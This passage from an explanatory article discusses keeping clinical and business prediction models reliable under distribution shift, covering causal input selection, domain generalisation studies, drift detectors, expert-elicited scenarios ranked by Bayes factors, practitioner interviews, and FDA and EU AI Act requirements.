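Fehr and colleagues' results suggest another limit of the 16-task comparison, which measured accuracy but not calibration. At the new hospital in the running example, a patient with a positive test result has an 81% chance of disease. The ordinary model estimates 90% and the surgery estimator estimates 69%. Both models put every other patient below 50%. With a cutoff of 50%, they label the same patients as sick and classify 91% of all patients correctly, so accuracy doesn't show which model estimates risk better.

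Empirical evidence on calibration is scarce. Van Amsterdam checked his theory against cardiovascular validation studies from a review by other researchers. The review's data included discrimination but not calibration, so he could not test whether models based on causes stayed calibrated on new data.

A fairer test would use a causal graph drawn in advance and a naturally occurring shift. The bicycle-rental experiment by Subbaswamy and colleagues came close to this, and its results were mixed.

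### Robust training without a graph

If choosing inputs by hand works poorly, an analyst might instead use an algorithm that needs no knowledge of how the data arise. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) tried such algorithms on intensive care records from one Boston hospital, predicting death, long stays, sepsis and the need for a ventilator.

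Neural networks trained on patients from 2008–2010 got worse over time, most of all for sepsis. On patients from 2017–2019, their area under the ROC curve for sepsis was 0.090 lower than that of networks trained on patients from those later years. The researchers estimate that if 11 of 100 new patients develop sepsis, the older networks would miss about one more case than in 2008–2010.

They then trained on 2008–2016 using several methods that look for patterns shared between periods or prepare for the worst period. Some methods also used up to 1,500 unlabelled records from 2017–2019. Some did slightly better than ordinary training on the same years and others slightly worse, and the team concluded that none made the models more robust. More recent data helped more, as ordinary training on 2008–2016 raised the area by up to 0.049 compared with training on 2008–2010 alone.

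A later and much larger study had more success with a method based on causal ideas. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) combined nine databases from the United States, Europe and China, covering about 400,000 patients. They used anchor regression and a new version of it built from decision trees, with the database each patient came from as the anchor.

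With the anchor penalty at its best strength, the tree version reduced the squared error in predicting creatinine, a marker of kidney function, by about 1% in four databases and about 3% in a Chinese children's hospital. These gains are small but useful. In several databases, a model trained only on local patients needed about twice as many patients to match the best anchor model as to match the version without the penalty.

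The strength is hard to choose. The usual method, leaving out one training database at a time, picked values that were reasonable for similar hospitals but too low for the most unusual ones. An expert's estimate of the size of future changes cannot go straight into the formula, because in the linear models the best strength also depended on an unrelated setting, the ordinary penalty for large coefficients. When the researchers made that penalty ten times larger, the best strength fell about tenfold.

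Londschien and colleagues did forecast roughly which databases would differ, though not which mechanisms would. Before testing, they set aside three databases that they expected to be especially different: the children's hospital, a hospital dataset limited to patients with suspected infections, and a group of hospitals with sparse records. They were right about the children's hospital, where a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients could match one trained on all the outside data.

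### A general rule and a specific forecast

Most of these studies test a general rule for choosing inputs or training models. Nastl and Hardt sorted inputs by their relationship to the outcome but did not ask anyone how the new setting would differ, so they would have selected the same inputs for any new setting. Fehr and colleagues chose the changes between settings themselves.

Forecasting a specific change can lead to a very different model from keeping only causes as inputs. In the hospital example, the test order is an effect of the disease, so keeping only causes leaves no inputs, and the model gives everyone a 20% risk. With wider testing, this model has a log loss of 0.500, worse than the original model's 0.488. If the staff correctly forecast how testing will change, the analyst can keep the order as an input and correct the risks to 32% and 8%, which lowers the loss to 0.453. Comparing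 only the first two models would make causal reasoning appear to worsen predictions.

The benchmark results are still a good reason to keep non-causal inputs when nobody can name a change that would make those inputs misleading. Nastl and Hardt suggest that causal methods may be useful for predicting deaths from pneumonia among patients treated outside hospital, and for predicting hospital deaths after a change of clinical information system. In both cases, people who know the process could say beforehand what will be different.

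## What use is the experts' knowledge once the model is running?

Once a hospital starts using a model, new inputs arrive every day, but confirmed diagnoses may take weeks. Many organisations therefore monitor the inputs. Software compares each new batch with the training data and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a set amount. But some of the changes it detects don't harm the model, and it can't detect failures that occur without any change in the inputs.

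*Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) describes a web shop that uses customers' age and recent page visits to predict who will leave. The shop runs a campaign aimed at young people, and its customers' average age falls, but the model's rule still works. Then a rival advertises a new product line to young people. The shop's young customers become less satisfied, visit fewer pages and start to switch, so the rule no longer holds. Both campaigns change an input and can trigger an alarm, but only the rival's breaks the model. The shop can't quickly check which kind of change it faces, because establishing that a customer has left may take a month or a year.

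The hospital example shows how a failure can escape notice. Suppose a new intake of junior doctors at the training hospital is worse at recognising the disease. They test 60% of sick patients instead of 80%, and 25% of healthy patients instead of 20%. Out of 1,000 patients, 120 sick and 200 healthy ones get the test. The total is still 320, so the order records look normal. But only 37.5% of tested patients are now sick, while the model still predicts 50%, and the risk for untested patients has doubled to 12%.

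Some alarms go off when nothing has changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, drew 30 daily batches at random from the same data that served as the reference. The population stability index, a common detector that sorts values into bins and compares the share in each, raised a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 cases and on about 2 days with batches of 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size. A low false alarm rate is not enough to recommend a detector, because another method that rarely raised false alarms also missed nearly all the real changes that Singh introduced.

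### Describing events before they happen

Leest and colleagues propose collecting experts' knowledge of possible events in advance. Engineers interview people in marketing, product development, business strategy and data engineering. They also look back at times when the model's performance dropped and check which inputs changed. They then write up each event as a scenario with these parts:

- the name and version of the model
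- a description of the event
- a probability distribution for each feature it would affect
- its likely severity, speed, duration and recurrence, and whether its likelihood is low, moderate or high
- a recommended response, if the expert has one

For the shop's own campaign, an expert might describe the average customer age with a normal distribution centred on 18 with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation describes the expert's uncertainty about the average, not how much customers' ages differ, so the expert is about 95% sure that the average will be between 16 and 20. Experts can also give a range in which every value is equally likely, a change relative to the training data, or a figure for one subgroup, such as young customers' page visits. The elicitation methods described earlier could supply these numbers.

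The expected duration of a change affects how the team responds. If a harmful change will soon pass, the team might switch to a simpler model for a while instead of retraining. If the change recurs, they might bring back an earlier version of the model.

### Comparing scenarios with new data

When the inputs drift, the software calculates how probable the new data would be under each scenario, averaging over the expert's uncertainty:

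P(data | scenario) = ∫ P(data | θ) P(θ | scenario) dθ

Here θ is the quantity the expert estimated, such as the average age. The Bayes factor is the result divided by the probability of the same data under the training values. A value above 1 means the scenario explains the new data better than no change does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers' ages in the training data have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 6. Nine new customers have an average age of 22. The average age of nine customers has a variance of 6²/9 = 4. If nothing has changed, this average follows a normal curve with mean 30 and variance 4, whose height at 22 is 0.0000669. Under the campaign scenario, the mean is 18 and the variance is 4 + 1² = 5, which gives a height of 0.0360. The Bayes factor is 0.0360/0.0000669, or about 540.

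The scenario for the rival's campaign predicts fewer page visits by young customers but no change in age, so its Bayes factor on this evidence is 1. The shop's own campaign ranks far above it, and the engineer has good reason to leave the model unchanged. If the scenarios involve several features that are nearly unrelated, the software can multiply the results for each feature; otherwise it needs a slower calculation. It can also weight each scenario by how likely the expert judged it to be.

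The next table shows what happens if the expert keeps the estimate of 18 but admits to more uncertainty.

| Average age of nine new customers | Bayes factor with a spread of 1 | Bayes factor with a spread of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 59 million | 29 million |
| 22 | 540 | 890 |
| 24 | 2.2 | 16 |

In the last row, the estimate is wrong by six years. If the software reports a scenario only when its Bayes factor is above 5, it misses the campaign when it uses the narrow spread and finds it when it uses the wide one. The wide spread does little harm when the estimate is exactly right, since it only halves an enormous Bayes factor.

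Leest and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated scenarios with a threshold of 5. Identification was generally most accurate when estimates were close to the truth and confident. Scenarios with larger errors could still be identified if the stated uncertainty was high enough. This may be hard to achieve, since experts' ranges tend to be too narrow.

### What the ranking can miss

The software can only rank scenarios that somebody has described. If a fault deletes the records of older customers, the average age falls, and unless somebody has written a scenario for the fault, the software will point to the campaign. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, give a similar example in which a sudden drop in young users' page visits could have three causes. A campaign for older shoppers may have temporarily changed the mix of visitors, in which case the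 team can wait. A rival's sale may have changed young users' behaviour, which calls for retraining. A change in the data format may have corrupted the inputs, which calls for a repair.

Two scenarios can also lead to the same inputs, as an outbreak and wider testing do for the new hospital's 50% testing rate. If the experts give both scenarios the same distribution for that rate, the Bayes factors are identical and the rate can't help distinguish between them. If the experts considered wider testing three times as likely as an outbreak before seeing the data, it remains three times as likely afterwards.

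This makes it risky to automate the response, which the method allows when the top scenario's Bayes factor passes a threshold. People who monitor models have also been wary of automation. In *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022) interviewed 13 practitioners, who discussed the need for systems that suggest actions and leave decisions such as retraining to people.

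A causal map of the system can help narrow down the cause of a shift, though the search sometimes ends without an answer. Leest and colleagues propose first finding which team's part of the system introduced the shift, then which component, and finally whether an outside event could explain it. Suppose customers become less active. If the customer base has become older and activity at each age is unchanged, the new age mix explains the drop. If the age mix is the same, the cause is something else, such as a software change or an outside event missing from the map.

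The system maps are a proposal with a research agenda, and the scenario method has been tested only in simulation. Its developers planned workshops, surveys and interviews with practitioners, but no field test appears to have followed.

### How teams work now

Interview studies from 2022 to 2024 describe monitoring that depended heavily on individuals. One practitioner interviewed by Shergadwala and colleagues had worked on an app whose use peaked at weekends, and asked how a monitoring system would tell this pattern from a real problem. Interviewees also wanted organisations to manage their models centrally instead of depending on whoever had built them.

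In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers. One estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. Several said that after an engineer left, colleagues struggled to interpret the limits that engineer had set for each input. At one company, new engineers shadowed experienced ones on call until they had learned which patterns mattered.

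*From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of 94 studies, reports that engineers often record their monitoring rules, such as raising an alert if the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%, only in chat messages or personal notes. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. Respondents reported difficulty setting alert thresholds and fatigue from too many alerts, and many still relied on manual monitoring.

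*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* takes the closest look at how teams use expert knowledge, through seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. In five of the seven sessions, people's knowledge of what correct results look like was largely unwritten. One participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool." Teams in only two sessions had turned this knowledge into automatic checks, such as checking that between 4% and 6% of cases are positive.

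Some of these teams could reach experts fairly easily. Analysts at one bank watched live data and had an established way to report new trends. But the teams lacked a way to record outside events systematically, so someone had to ask about each alarm. One participant described models that retrained on data distorted by a temporary event and then did worse when the event ended. If an expert had recorded how long the event would last, the team could have left those data out.

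Acting on a model's predictions can also hide the outcomes needed to check them. If a warning leads staff to intervene and the patient is not readmitted, nobody learns whether the patient would otherwise have come back. Teams in two sessions dealt with this by making predictions for a small group without acting on them. Other teams could not do this because of regulation or the risk of losses. A hospital would face the same objection if withholding care could harm patients.

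None of the 37 participants used scenario models, written playbooks of outside events or causal graphs of the data-generating process in production. The groups were small and recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, so other organisations may use these methods. Evidence that monitoring works is scarce more generally. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) examined 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine evaluated it in live use, and 45 gave no formal evaluation.

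### A written record of assumptions

A hospital that has already interviewed its experts can keep their answers in a form the next analyst can use. The record should include the causal graph, the expected range of each change, the evidence that would contradict each assumption, and who needs to know if such evidence appears. The scenario format described above covers events and responses but has no field for contrary evidence.

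This is what part of the record might look like at the new hospital:

| Assumption | Source | Evidence against it | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of patients have the disease | Public health staff | 29 or more sick patients in a random 100 | Public health doctor, analyst |
| Doctors test 25% to 60% of healthy patients | Ward doctors | Fewer than 36% or more than 64% of all patients tested | Ward manager, analyst |
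| Doctors test at least 80% of sick patients | Ward doctors | Fewer than 34 of 50 sick patients tested | Head of the ward, analyst |
| Every recorded order came from a doctor | Data engineer | Orders with no doctor's name | Data engineer |

If 20% of patients are sick and doctors test exactly 80% of the sick patients, chance alone would produce the results in the first and third rows no more than about 2% of the time. The limits in the second row come from the experts' range. Out of 1,000 patients, doctors test 160 sick ones and between 200 and 480 healthy ones, so the total should be between 360 and 640. An alarm based on the training hospital's 32% would go off as soon as the new hospital's records arrived, even though the experts expected the increase. A rate of 50% is within the record's limits, so it needs no alarm.

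A rate within the limits doesn't prove the assumptions right, as the example of the junior doctors showed. The third row could reveal that problem, because doctors who test only 60% of sick patients would test about 30 of the 50. To find those 50, the hospital has to check randomly chosen patients for the disease, whether or not a doctor ordered the test. If it used only patients with a diagnosis on file, testing would look more complete than it is, because untested sick patients are less likely to be diagnosed.

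Each entry also needs a date, the model's version and any dissenting opinion. Naming a job as well as a person under "whom to tell" helps when staff leave. The hospital should review the affected entries whenever someone plans a relevant change, such as a new analyser, because waiting for an alarm would waste the advance notice.

### What regulators ask for

In the United States, a manufacturer may need new authorisation before significantly changing a medical device. A 2022 law allows the Food and Drug Administration to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In its guidance for devices that use AI, the agency asks the manufacturer to describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows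 the plan.

These plans are optional, and they cover changes to the device rather than to the hospitals that use it. Still, experts' forecasts can help a manufacturer decide which modifications to include. If clinicians say that hospitals often add the test to their admission panels, the plan could include recalibration for local testing rates and specify a minimum number of confirmed diagnoses and a required level of accuracy.

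The European Union's AI Act addresses the setting of use more directly. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. Developers must also formulate their assumptions about what the data measure and represent. A causal graph and a record like the one above could help meet both requirements, though the Act prescribes neither.

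These requirements do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In general, a system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Separate terms apply to systems intended for public authorities.

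The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to plan how they will monitor those systems after release. The amendment removed the obligation to follow a European Commission template for these plans, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports. Providers are therefore freer to organise their plans around the changes their experts expect.
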